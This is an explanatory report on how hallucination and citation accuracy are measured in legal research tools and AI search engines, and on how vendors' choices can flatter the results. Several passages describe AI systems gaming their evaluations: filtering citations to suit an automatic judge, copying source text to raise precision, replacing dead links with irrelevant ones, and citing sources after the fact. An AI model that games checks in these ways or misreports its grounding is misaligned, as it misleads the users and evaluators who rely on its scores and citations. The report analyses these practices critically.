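The researchers acknowledge that the audit's rates also do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in practice. They add that only the vendors know what queries lawyers send, and that these queries are changing quickly and depend partly on the claims under test, because lawyers who believe a tool is reliable will ask it different things. The paper's abstract is worded less carefully, stating that the tools hallucinate "between 17% and 33% of the time", which readers could easily take as a rate in ordinary use.

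Hallucination rates depended heavily on the type of question. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 1 of the 30 factual recall questions but on 16 of the 80 general research questions. Westlaw's rate ranged from 17% on factual recall to 41% on questions that depended on place or date. A firm that mostly looks up who wrote an opinion would see far fewer hallucinations than one that works on unsettled law.

### The wrong product, and the rerun

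The first version of the audit, published in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Emily Colbert, who manages Practical Law, wrote in Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* that the company had not built Ask Practical Law AI for research into cases and statutes. LawNext agreed that the comparison was unfair and pointed out that Dahn's "nearly zero" had referred to AI-Assisted Research.

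This was a fair objection, but Thomson Reuters was partly responsible for the problem. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawNext that they had asked for access to AI-Assisted Research three times without success. The company did provide access around the time of publication. (Colbert dates this to the days before the study appeared, whereas the paper puts it afterwards.)

The researchers ran the same questions on the right product, AI-Assisted Research, between 23 and 27 May and added the results within days. It gave more than twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, 85 against 40, but also nearly twice as many hallucinated ones. As a share of complete answers, the two tools hallucinated about equally often, so the new results did not help Thomson Reuters.

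Dahn replied for Thomson Reuters that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the audit included types of question that customers rarely or never asked. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared the 90% figure with the audit's 42%.

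A different mix of the audit's four groups of questions could not explain the gap, because Westlaw's best result in any group was 73% accuracy, on questions with a false premise. Even if every incomplete answer, including refusals, counted as accurate, its best group would reach only 83%. So either customers ask easier questions within each group, or the company's lawyers graded more leniently, or one of the two sets of grades is wrong. Outsiders cannot tell which without the company's questions and grading rules, which Dahn's reply does not include. His figure also means that roughly one answer in ten was inaccurate, which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier claim to avoid hallucinations.

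LexisNexis had a better audit result. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Pfeifer said that the company's own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination" and that a new version from late April had addressed many of the problems. The company released no figures with this statement. It then used the audit to advertise its product. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) claims accurate answers at "more than three times" the rate of Ask Practical Law AI, the product that Thomson Reuters had called unsuitable for the test. The same page says "our promise to you is not perfection" and promises only that the linked citations are free of hallucinations.

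### Why there are so few audits like this one

Vendors can slow or prevent an audit. LexisNexis's terms of service forbid automated access, so the researchers had to paste each question into the product by hand. When the audit began, Thomson Reuters sold AI-Assisted Research to law firms but did not generally offer it to researchers. Startups with similar products were even more restrictive. These restrictions and the labour of checking answers limited the audit to 202 questions rather than several thousand.

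Customers with access to a product do not necessarily produce better evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the university's summary of the audit, reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested an AI product for nearly a year and a half without developing "hard metrics", because checking its output took so much work.

Repeating an audit is also difficult because every question passes through the vendor's servers, and the vendor could correct the answers to those questions without making the product more reliable. Magesh and colleagues published half of their dataset and withheld a random half for future tests. This stops models from learning the withheld questions from the public web, but the vendors have already received all 202 questions.

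### Newer products

The 2024 results are weak evidence about the tools lawyers use now. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and that Westlaw's current CoCounsel followed in August 2025.

Court records show that lawyers still file errors from these tools. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer over briefs prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. In October 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), another federal court dealt with a filer who had relied on a Westlaw AI tool for points of law and conceded not checking them. Like complaints about clinical summaries, these cases show that failures happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many sound filings the same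 tools helped produce.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) did measure a rate, but on a different task. It tested features of Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI that compare the laws of all fifty states. The 1,647 yes-or-no questions asked whether a given state had a particular rule on unemployment insurance, and the answer key came from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 50% for answering yes to every question.

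The closest thing to a fabrication in this test is a false positive, where the tool reports a rule that the state does not have. Westlaw AI produced 596 false positives and Lexis+ AI only 97. But Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the rules that did exist, so part of its advantage came from rarely answering yes. It gave false positives on about 6% of all questions, but they made up 31% of its yes answers. For Westlaw AI, the figures were 36% and 50%.

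Both tools probably did somewhat better than these scores suggest. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut background that they gave the other systems. The answer key also had gaps. When the researchers checked the apparent errors of STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, they found many real rules that the government's lawyers had missed. Correcting for these raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92% and appears to have removed roughly 135 of its 181 false positives. The researchers did not make the same correction for the commercial tools. If it removed as many false positives for Westlaw AI, more than 450 would remain.

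## Who chooses the test: legal AI benchmarks and vendors' own figures

Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools without the vendors' cooperation and struggled to get access to one of the tools. Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, avoided this problem by inviting vendors to take part in its studies. But it also let them withdraw before publication, which gave them some control over which results became public.

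### Two studies and the vendors that left them

The first study appeared in February 2025. Law firms wrote more than 500 questions with reference answers, according to Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms*. For comparison, practising lawyers answered the same questions without AI, unaware that they were in a study. Vals AI graded the answers with software because grading by hand would have taken more than 400 hours.

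Five vendors entered: Thomson Reuters with CoCounsel, LexisNexis with Lexis+ AI, vLex with Vincent AI, and two startups, Harvey and Vecflow, the maker of a tool called Oliver. These are the best published scores for each task, from Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025) and the February report on the study by the blog LawSites (2025):

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about supplied documents | 70.1% | Harvey, 94.8% |
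| Summarising documents | 50.3% | CoCounsel, 77.2% |
| Analysing court transcripts | 53.7% | Harvey, 77.8% |
| Extracting data | 71.1% | Harvey, 75.1% |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | Harvey, 80.2% |
| Marking up contracts | 79.7% | Harvey, 65.0% |
| Research in company filings | 70.1% | Oliver, 55.2% |

None of these figures is a fabrication rate, because an answer can lose marks for leaving something out and a refusal also loses marks. LawSites found it odd that the study praised Vincent AI for declining to answer when it lacked data, yet scored it lower for doing so.

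Vendors chose which tasks to enter and could pull out of any of them before publication. Harvey withdrew from the research in company filings, which left Oliver as the only AI tool on that task, and vLex withdrew from the chronologies. After Vals AI had written the report, LexisNexis withdrew from everything except a planned test of legal research. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that an upgrade to its product had made the results "out-of-date and inaccurate" (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI benchmarking* predicted that people would take the withdrawal, "rightly or wrongly", as a sign of bad results. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the scores.

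The choice of tasks can distort a comparison even if nobody withdraws. CoCounsel had the highest average in the study, 79.5%, but over only four tasks. Thomson Reuters lists these as data extraction, document questions, summaries and chronologies. Harvey averaged 77.5% over six tasks, including contract mark-up, its weakest. On CoCounsel's four tasks, Harvey averaged 80.6%.

The second study, published in October 2025, covered legal research, as the Stanford audit had. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) began with 200 questions from law firms about US law, and the team later discarded one. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product each came from. At least two people graded each answer, and a third checked every score of zero.

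None of the five original vendors appears in the results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason, according to the October report by LawSites (2025). vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying that the test did not suit AI tools built for large organisations. The results cover ChatGPT and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, compared with 71% for the lawyers.

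Readers also cannot tell from these scores how often the products fabricated. Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and both a wrong answer and no answer earned zero. They also gave up to three points for citations. An answer could score one because a citation did not support it or because a statement had no citation, so readers cannot separate misgrounded statements from uncited ones.

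Vals AI intended to repeat its study of vendors' products every year, but its legal tests from autumn 2026 cover general-purpose models. One of these tests, *Immigration Bench* (2026), evaluated 25 models on 262 questions about US immigration law. Its results are informative about the models that legal products build on, but a product's search step and document collection can make the product perform better or worse than its underlying model.

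### What withdrawals do to the published scores

Suppose that 100 vendors each sell a system that fabricates on 2% of questions. Each vendor runs a 200-question test, on which such a system fabricates four times on average, and publishes the result only if its system fabricated no more than twice. About 24 of the vendors would publish, and their reported fabrication rates would average about 0.8%. Each report would be truthful, but a buyer who relied on them would underestimate the products' fabrication rate by more than half.

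The vendors that withdrew may have had reasons other than their scores. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that large companies have more to lose from a comparison than startups do, since even a result one point below a rival's would be unwelcome. It also mentions at least one major vendor that took part in the research study and then kept its results private. Whatever the motive, a vendor that can see its score before deciding whether to publish it is more likely to publish a good score than a bad one.

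Startups have the opposite incentive. Alexi (2025) announced that the October study had validated its product's performance, and added that many well-known companies had chosen not to participate. The study provides evidence about Alexi, but not about how Alexi compares with the products most lawyers use.

Vals AI discloses its terms and its customer relationship with at least one participant. Fewer participants might have joined if they had not had the right to withdraw. Artificial Lawyer reported that Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI compared getting everyone to join the first study to a "diplomatic mission".

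### Harvey's 1 false statement in 500

Harvey also tests AI systems on its own benchmark, BigLaw Bench. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) describes it as a public version of the dataset the company uses internally to evaluate models on legal work. Harvey reports that its assistant makes about 1 false statement in 500 on this benchmark.

That figure is for statements, whereas a lawyer usually wants to know whether a whole answer is safe to use. If a fraction p of statements are false and errors are independent, the chance that an answer of k statements contains at least one is:

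1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1/500 and k = 30, this comes to about 5.8%, or roughly one answer in 17. A lawyer who read ten such answers in a day would have about a 45% chance of seeing at least one false statement.

If 1 in 500 statements is false, an answer of 30 statements contains 0.06 false statements on average, however the errors are spread. The share of answers affected is 0.06 divided by the average number of false statements in an affected answer. That share is at most 6%, when every affected answer has exactly one false statement. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same answer, so the share is usually lower. If affected answers average three false statements each, it is 2%.

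Clustering also makes the rate less certain, because ten false statements from a single answer may amount to one failure. The same problem arises when one patient has many summaries.

Scores on legal benchmarks change just as sharply depending on what is counted. On Immigration Bench, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, met 75.4% of the graders' criteria on average but met all of them on only 26.3% of questions. According to Fortune (2026), an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 90.9% on BigLaw Bench. Blockchain News (2026) reported that the model passed only 7.1% of tasks on a newer Harvey benchmark that same month.

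The newer benchmark has harder tasks, and to pass one a model must also meet all of its roughly 60 criteria. A model with an independent 96% chance of meeting each criterion would pass about 9% of such tasks. A missed criterion is often an omission, so none of these figures measures the rate of fabrication.

### How a sample can flatter a product

Harvey wrote the test, sells the product and reported the result. Like any vendor that tests its own product, it has many choices that can lower the failure rate without improving the product, though this does not make its figure wrong.

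The simplest way to make a tool look more reliable is to test it on easy questions. A hypothetical research tool might fail on 0.5% of routine questions and 8% of hard ones. If a fifth of lawyers' questions are hard, it would fail on 2% overall. On a test with only 5% hard questions, it would fail on about 0.9%.

Small details in a question can also make it easier. In the October study, Vals AI told the products which jurisdiction's law to search, and acknowledges that this may not have fully tested their ability to find sources. Test-makers can also make a test harder. Leading models' scores on BigLaw Bench had climbed from about 60% to 90% by February 2026, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026). Harvey set out to make its newer test, which covers legal research, "a hard benchmark".

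A tester can also improve a tool's results by dropping questions it failed. If a tool fails on 4 of 200 questions and the vendor discards two of those four as badly worded, the failure rate falls from 2% to about 1%. Some questions are faulty, and the one that Vals AI discarded named the wrong jurisdiction. But three of the four AI products had noticed the mistake and answered correctly, so dropping the question did not improve their scores. To avoid suspicion, a tester can decide which questions are faulty before seeing any answers, or publish the results both with and without them.

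Tuning on the test is harder to avoid, because engineers fix the failures they know about. If they correct the four failures and run the same 200 questions again, the tool may get a perfect score even if its failure rate on lawyers' other questions has barely changed.

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a vendor can also run each question several times and keep the best answer. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of failing, three attempts would all fail on only 8 questions in a million. A lawyer who asks once would still face the 2% risk. Vals AI ran every question at least three times to reduce this variation, but does not explain how it turned several responses into the one it graded.

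Finally, the tested version of a product may differ from the one customers use. A vendor could test a slower, more expensive configuration than customers normally get, or keep advertising a result after switching to a cheaper model. A test can also understate how well a product works. The October study allowed no follow-up questions and used none of the products' special workflows, so a lawyer who used both might get better answers.

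### The best of fifty tests

A vendor can avoid all of these faults in every individual test and still mislead by choosing which test to report. Take a system that fails on 2% of questions. The chance that it gets through a random 200-question test without a failure is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. If the vendor runs 50 such tests, each with fresh questions, the chance that at least one is clean is:

1 − (1 − 0.018)^50 ≈ 59%

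A company that tests its product every week will have about 50 results after a year, and its marketing department may pick the best one without any plan to deceive.

A buyer who sees only the clean test would apply the rule of three and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1.5%, when the true rate is 2%. The rule assumes that the tester would have reported any result, but here the buyer sees only the best of 50 results.

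If the buyer knew about the other 49 tests, they could correct for the selection. The upper bound would be about 3.4%, the failure rate at which the chance of even one clean test in 50 is only 5%. Combining all the results would be better still. The 50 tests contain 10,000 questions, and about 200 failures among them would give an estimate of 2% with an upper bound of about 2.2%. The vendor therefore has excellent evidence about its product, but the buyer has seen only the least representative test.

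If the vendor reuses the same 200 questions every week, a clean result is less likely, because the system will tend to fail on the same ones. But the vendor will be more tempted to tune the system to those questions.

### Remedies and the vendors' objections

The best protection against easy questions is to sample from real use. A vendor could give an outsider a numbered list of every query from a given month, with the text removed. The outsider would pick 1,000 numbers at random, and the vendor would hand over those queries with the answers customers received. This also guarantees that the test covers the version customers were using that month.

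Vendors object, with good reason, that the logs are confidential. A lawyer's question may reveal a client's plans or a weak point in the client's case, and the vendor may have promised never to show it to anyone. Removing names helps, but an unusual set of facts can still identify a client, and deleting those facts changes the question. Law firms could instead review random samples of their own queries and report only the totals. But the firms that agree to do this may not be typical, which brings back the problem of voluntary participation.

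Logs may also make a tool look more reliable than a new user would find it, because lawyers stop asking the kinds of question it has answered badly. When failures are very rare, a plain random sample has to be very large, so a tester may need to sample suspicious cases more heavily and then correct for the oversampling.

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to tune a model to the test. Vals AI gave no vendor its 200 questions in advance. For a test of 23 models on civil legal problems, it used half of its 504 scenarios and held back the rest for private validation, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). If a model later does much better on the used half than on the held-back half, tuning is a likely explanation.

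Keeping the questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Vals AI itself did not discover that two questions named the wrong jurisdiction until after it had collected the answers. The questions also become less secret once they have passed through a vendor's servers.

The Stanford researchers registered their test in advance, which keeps a tester from changing it afterwards. But a vendor could still try many sets of questions in private and register the one on which its product did best. Registration works best when an outsider supplies questions the vendor has never seen and the registry lists every test the vendor has started, including those it never published.

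Reporting every run would stop vendors from advertising the best of fifty, but nobody outside a company can count its private tests, and it would be unreasonable to demand the result of every experiment run during development. A more practical rule is that any advertised figure must come from a test the vendor announced beforehand. An organiser like Vals AI could apply a similar rule by letting vendors withdraw only before they see their scores. Some vendors would then refuse to enter, but at least their decision would not depend on the result.

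Vendors also object that their products change too fast for such tests. The October 2025 study used answers collected in July. Artificial Lawyer considers it fair to complain that three months is a long time in legal AI, although every participant faced the same delay. LexisNexis may well have been right that its February scores no longer described its product. But a vendor's own figures go out of date just as quickly, which is a reason to print the date and version beside every result and to retest after a major update.

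Frequent retesting is expensive if lawyers have to grade every answer. For Vals AI's newer *Legal Research Bench*, lawyers still write the questions and marking criteria, but a language model does all the grading. This makes each new version much cheaper to test, but the scores are reliable only if the model grades accurately.

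## Checking whether cited sources support the answers of AI search engines

AI search engines such as Perplexity answer questions in prose and attach links to web pages. The vendor is in effect claiming that these pages support the answer. A grader can test this claim by comparing each page with the sentence that cites it, without knowing whether the answer is true. This is usually easier than grading legal research, and it comes closer to measuring fabrication.

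### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A grader puts "According to this source" in front of a statement and decides whether an ordinary listener would agree with the resulting sentence. Only the source that the system identified counts, so a statement fails if only some other page supports it.

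The grader first works out what the statement means in context. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and a chatbot replies, "He was 25 years old." The grader expands this into a full sentence about Harrison and the album *Wonderwall Music*. The source says Harrison was born in February 1943 and the album was released in November 1968, so the answer passes even though the source doesn't state his age.

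How much a grader may infer is a matter of judgement. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. To accept the statement that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes, a grader must add the numbers, know that these films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions.

### Citation recall and precision

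AIS gives a verdict on one statement. To score whole answers, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used two measures:

- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their citations fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support their statement.

They treated each sentence as one statement and left out sentences that make no claim about the world, such as questions to the user.

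Suppose someone asks about visiting a museum, and the engine replies with four sentences and five citations, to pages A to E:

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opens at 10 a.m. (A) | A gives this opening time | Yes | A |
| It closes on Mondays and throughout January. (B, C) | B mentions only Mondays, C only January | Yes, from B and C together | B, C |
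| Adults pay £8 and children enter free. (D, E) | D lists £8 for adults but £4 for children; E describes another museum | No | None |
| Visitors can park behind the building. | No citation | No | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%.

Pages B and C each support only half of their sentence. Liu and colleagues count such partial citations if they fully support the sentence together but none does so alone. Page D also gives partial support, but it does not count because no cited page supports the claim that children enter free. The parking sentence lowers recall but does not change precision.

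Neither measure gives a fabrication rate. Half the sentences lack full support, but only the one about prices contradicts its source. The parking advice may well come from page A, in which case its only fault is a missing link.

### The 2023 audit

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four engines. They drew the questions from past Google searches, an Oxford college's entrance exam, Reddit and other sources. Some of the Reddit questions were only moments old, so the engines could not copy the replies. Thirty-four crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test graded the answers, taking about four minutes for each answer with citations. Three workers graded each answer in a sample of 250, and pairs of graders agreed more than 82% of the time.

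| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

YouChat, which often cited nothing, lowered the average recall to 51.5%; the other three engines averaged 65%. Recall was also higher for Google searches that a Wikipedia passage could answer (58.5%) than for the exam's essay questions (44.3%).

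Grading by hand is expensive, so researchers soon began to automate it. Also in 2023, Gao, Yen and colleagues released ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations with a classifier trained to detect whether one text follows from another. But Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) noted in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that it was still unclear whether a language model could replace human judges.

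### Newer tests

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues compared the language model GPT-4o's ratings of whether cited passages support an answer with those of human judges. They used entries to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies trained judges. Research teams entered 45 systems, which answered questions from a fixed collection of web passages. The judges and GPT-4o rated whether each cited passage gave full, partial or no support. On the 22 topics that the judges rated without seeing GPT-4o's ratings, GPT-4o and the judges agreed on 56% of 6,742 ratings. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the judges.

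When another person re-examined 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the human judges, that person sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original judge about a third of the time. Some of the original judges had overlooked supporting text in the middle of a passage. Others seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic.

Other tests first check whether a link leads to the right page, or to any page. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's test of eight AI search tools. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error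 rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 cited web addresses that led to error pages.

These are serious failures at a simple task, but the researchers acknowledge that the task may not reflect typical use. Most people ask a search engine a question without already having a passage from the answer's source. The result therefore gives little indication of how often ordinary answers misreport the pages they cite.

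A link may be broken because the AI invented it or because a real page has disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up broken links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had no copy, they classed the link as hallucinated, meaning that the page probably never existed. Across ten models and agents, 5–18% of links were broken and 3–13% were hallucinated by this definition. Of the links from OpenAI's deep-research agent, 10.1% were broken, but about two-thirds of those pages had once existed.

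The true hallucination rates could be lower than Rao and colleagues report, although they describe their rates as conservative lower bounds. The archive is incomplete, and a real page counts as hallucinated if it has since disappeared and the archive never copied it.

A working link does not show that the page supports the sentence citing it. The SourceCheckup study tested whether sources supported the medical statements that cited them. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, recounts that valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even from models with retrieval. The article adds that a source may support a claim but still be inadequate for the user's situation. A trial in healthy young men might support a sentence about a drug word for word but be a poor guide for an elderly patient.

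In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. They ran one agent with 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported the sentences that cited them in only 39–77% of cases.

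When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the rate of support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the exact rates are dated.

The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper lists. The paper says that some models completed 83.3% or 96.7% of their reports, and these percentages are possible with 30 questions but not with 130.

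### Why the rates cannot be compared

It would be wrong to conclude from these tests that search engines got better or worse between 2023 and 2026. They differ in almost every respect:

| Test | Source of the questions | Judge | Counting unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The researchers, from existing and new collections | Crowd workers | Sentences and citations |
| Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues | The organisers, from Bing search logs | NIST's judges and GPT-4o | Sentences paired with their first citation |
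| Columbia Journalism Review | The researchers, from news articles | The researchers | Answers |
| Rao and colleagues | Existing benchmarks | Software | Links |
| Onweller and colleagues | Existing benchmarks | A language model, calibrated on 50–100 hand-checked verdicts | Sentences paired with each citation |

The three scoring methods would give different scores even with the same questions and a perfect judge. Under the 2023 rules, the museum answer has a citation precision of 60%. The TREC study scores only the first citation in each sentence, with one point for full support and half a point for partial support. Pages A, B and D earn 2 points out of 3, or 67%. Onweller and colleagues test every citation separately and pass it only if the page supports the facts in the sentence. On a strict reading, only page A passes, so the score is 20%.

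Each rule has a drawback. The TREC rule halved the credit for the sentence about closing days because it left page C unchecked. The rule in *Cited but Not Verified* penalises an engine for combining two pages, which is one of the main reasons to use such an engine. The 2023 rule handles combined support well but gives no credit for a sentence that is nine-tenths supported.

The studies also treat uncited sentences differently. These sentences lower recall in the 2023 audit, and the TREC study counts them as unsupported in its own version of recall. The software that Onweller and colleagues used assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. It would not check the parking sentence in the museum answer, because that sentence comes at the end, with no citation after it. If the answer had opened with that sentence, the software would have checked it against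 page A.

Web pages also change. Suppose an engine correctly reports a registration deadline from a county's website, and the county then updates the page for the next election. A grader who opens the link a month later will think the engine invented the date. A grader can also make the opposite error, accepting an answer that misreported the page because someone has since corrected the page to match it. Testers can avoid both errors by saving each cited page when the answer arrives. Using TREC's fixed collection also avoids them, but it doesn't test search on the live web.

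Studies also differ in how they count pages that block automated visitors. Rao and colleagues did not count these as broken, because most of them open normally in a browser, but Onweller and colleagues counted blocked access as a failed link.

### Raising the score without improving the answers

An engine can improve both recall and precision by saying less. If the museum answer consisted only of its first sentence, it would score 100% on both but would not warn the visitor against going on a Monday. In one ranking from the TREC study, the system with the highest precision wrote about five sentences per answer. The second-place system scored almost as high with more than 13, so longer answers can also score well, but a buyer should still ask how much each system wrote.

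NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the questions in the 2023 audit, while the other engines answered nearly all of them. Its scores were still no better than Perplexity's, so the questions it declined were apparently not the ones it would have answered badly.

Copying is more reliable because a copied sentence is almost always supported by the page it came from. Liu and colleagues found that Bing Chat, which had the highest precision, also stayed closest to the wording of its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution, so the citations were accurate but the answer was mostly irrelevant. Across the four engines, higher precision went with lower helpfulness ratings (a correlation of −0.96), although four engines are too few to establish a general rule.

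A developer can also tune a system to the judge. *Insider Knowledge*, a 2026 study of how far systems can exploit knowledge of an evaluation, reports that filtering a system's citations before submission raised its support score from 0.83 to 0.99 in a TREC track with an automatic judge. The filter worked much like the judge, so the near-perfect score was partly circular. In another track, where people judged the citations, variants of the approach scored between 0.59 and 0.80.

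Fixing broken links is useful, but it does not ensure that the cited pages support the answer. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, fewer than 1% of the links in the models' final answers were confirmed as broken. A model could achieve this by replacing a dead link with a working link to an irrelevant page. It could also write a sentence from memory and then find a page that happens to agree, since none of these scores measures whether the engine used the page it cites.

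### A dispute over the tested interface

In October 2026, Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, published results from a test of seven AI products on questions about the midterm elections. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers took their questions verbatim from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. This makes the test closer to real use than most, although people may phrase questions differently for a chatbot than for a search box.

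In the October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. These rates count false answers, whether or not the cited sources support them. An engine that accurately quotes last year's deadline from an old page therefore fails this test, even though it passes the "according to" test. Gardner's announcement does not identify who judged the answers.

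Other election studies found higher rates by counting different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that nearly a third of voting answers in one study were incomplete or outdated. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that nearly 36% of answers about elections in another study contained a factual error. An incomplete answer can still be accurate, and a question about a candidate's record can be answered wrongly in different ways than one about polling hours.

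The nonprofit found that, on voting questions, Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. NPR covered the findings in November in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of their work through its API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive, according to the company's statement in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar.

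Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a consumer app can add instructions and search settings that the API lacks. The company had also recently changed the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. Voters were also using the app. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that elections and voting made up more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day, compared with about 0.5% in a week shortly before mid-October, according to its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026).

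Safeguards may have been off, but that does not show that the app was more accurate. The company's statement, as Bot Mutiny reports it, included no error rate for the app. The nonprofit's reply is also hard to assess without the size and results of its comparison. If it asked 50 questions through each interface and about a third of the answers were wrong, the difference between the two error rates would have a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points, so a much more accurate app could look comparable. With 400 questions each, the margin would shrink to about 6.5 points.

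The dispute affects Claude's ranking more than the overall result. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, leaving Claude out would lower the combined error rate from 13.9% to about 11%.

Earlier testers also had to choose between developer interfaces and consumer versions. An article in the Las Vegas Sun describes a 2024 test in which about 50 experts rated half of the models' answers to voters' questions inaccurate. The testers also used developer interfaces and acknowledged that the web versions might answer differently. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a test under consumer conditions, including a free ChatGPT account and a Google account with a history of browsing election-sceptic material. These conditions are closer to what voters see, but the test's main round collected only 402 responses, whereas the nonprofit had analysed 151,872 by late October.

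Web interfaces also make a test harder to repeat. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of medical references, notes that testers who use them cannot control the model's randomness or its hidden instructions. As a compromise, testers could run the large test through the API and put a random subset of the same questions to the app on the same day. Judges who do not know which interface produced each answer could then grade both sets of answers, and the testers could publish both error rates.

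## Planted phrases: did the system use the source it cites?

A model may answer from memory and then cite a passage that agrees with its answer, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. Citation recall and precision cannot detect it.

### Right for the wrong reason

In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the search step returns two documents. One states that Berlin is the capital, the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. The system answers "Berlin". A citation to the nightlife document would be wrong. The model could correctly cite the first document either because it took the answer from there or because it already had the answer and picked a document that contained it. The output is the same either way, so nobody can tell which happened by comparing the answer with the document.

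By their definition, a citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The cited document is among those the system retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A grader can check the first two by reading. The third concerns what the model would have written with different documents, so a tester has to change the documents and ask again.

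Some systems fail the causal condition by design, because they write the answer first and then search for pages to cite. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's research tool added its citations this way. Wallat and colleagues tested a more promising design, in which the model writes the answer and its citations together. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for grounded answers. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to another document and asked the question again.

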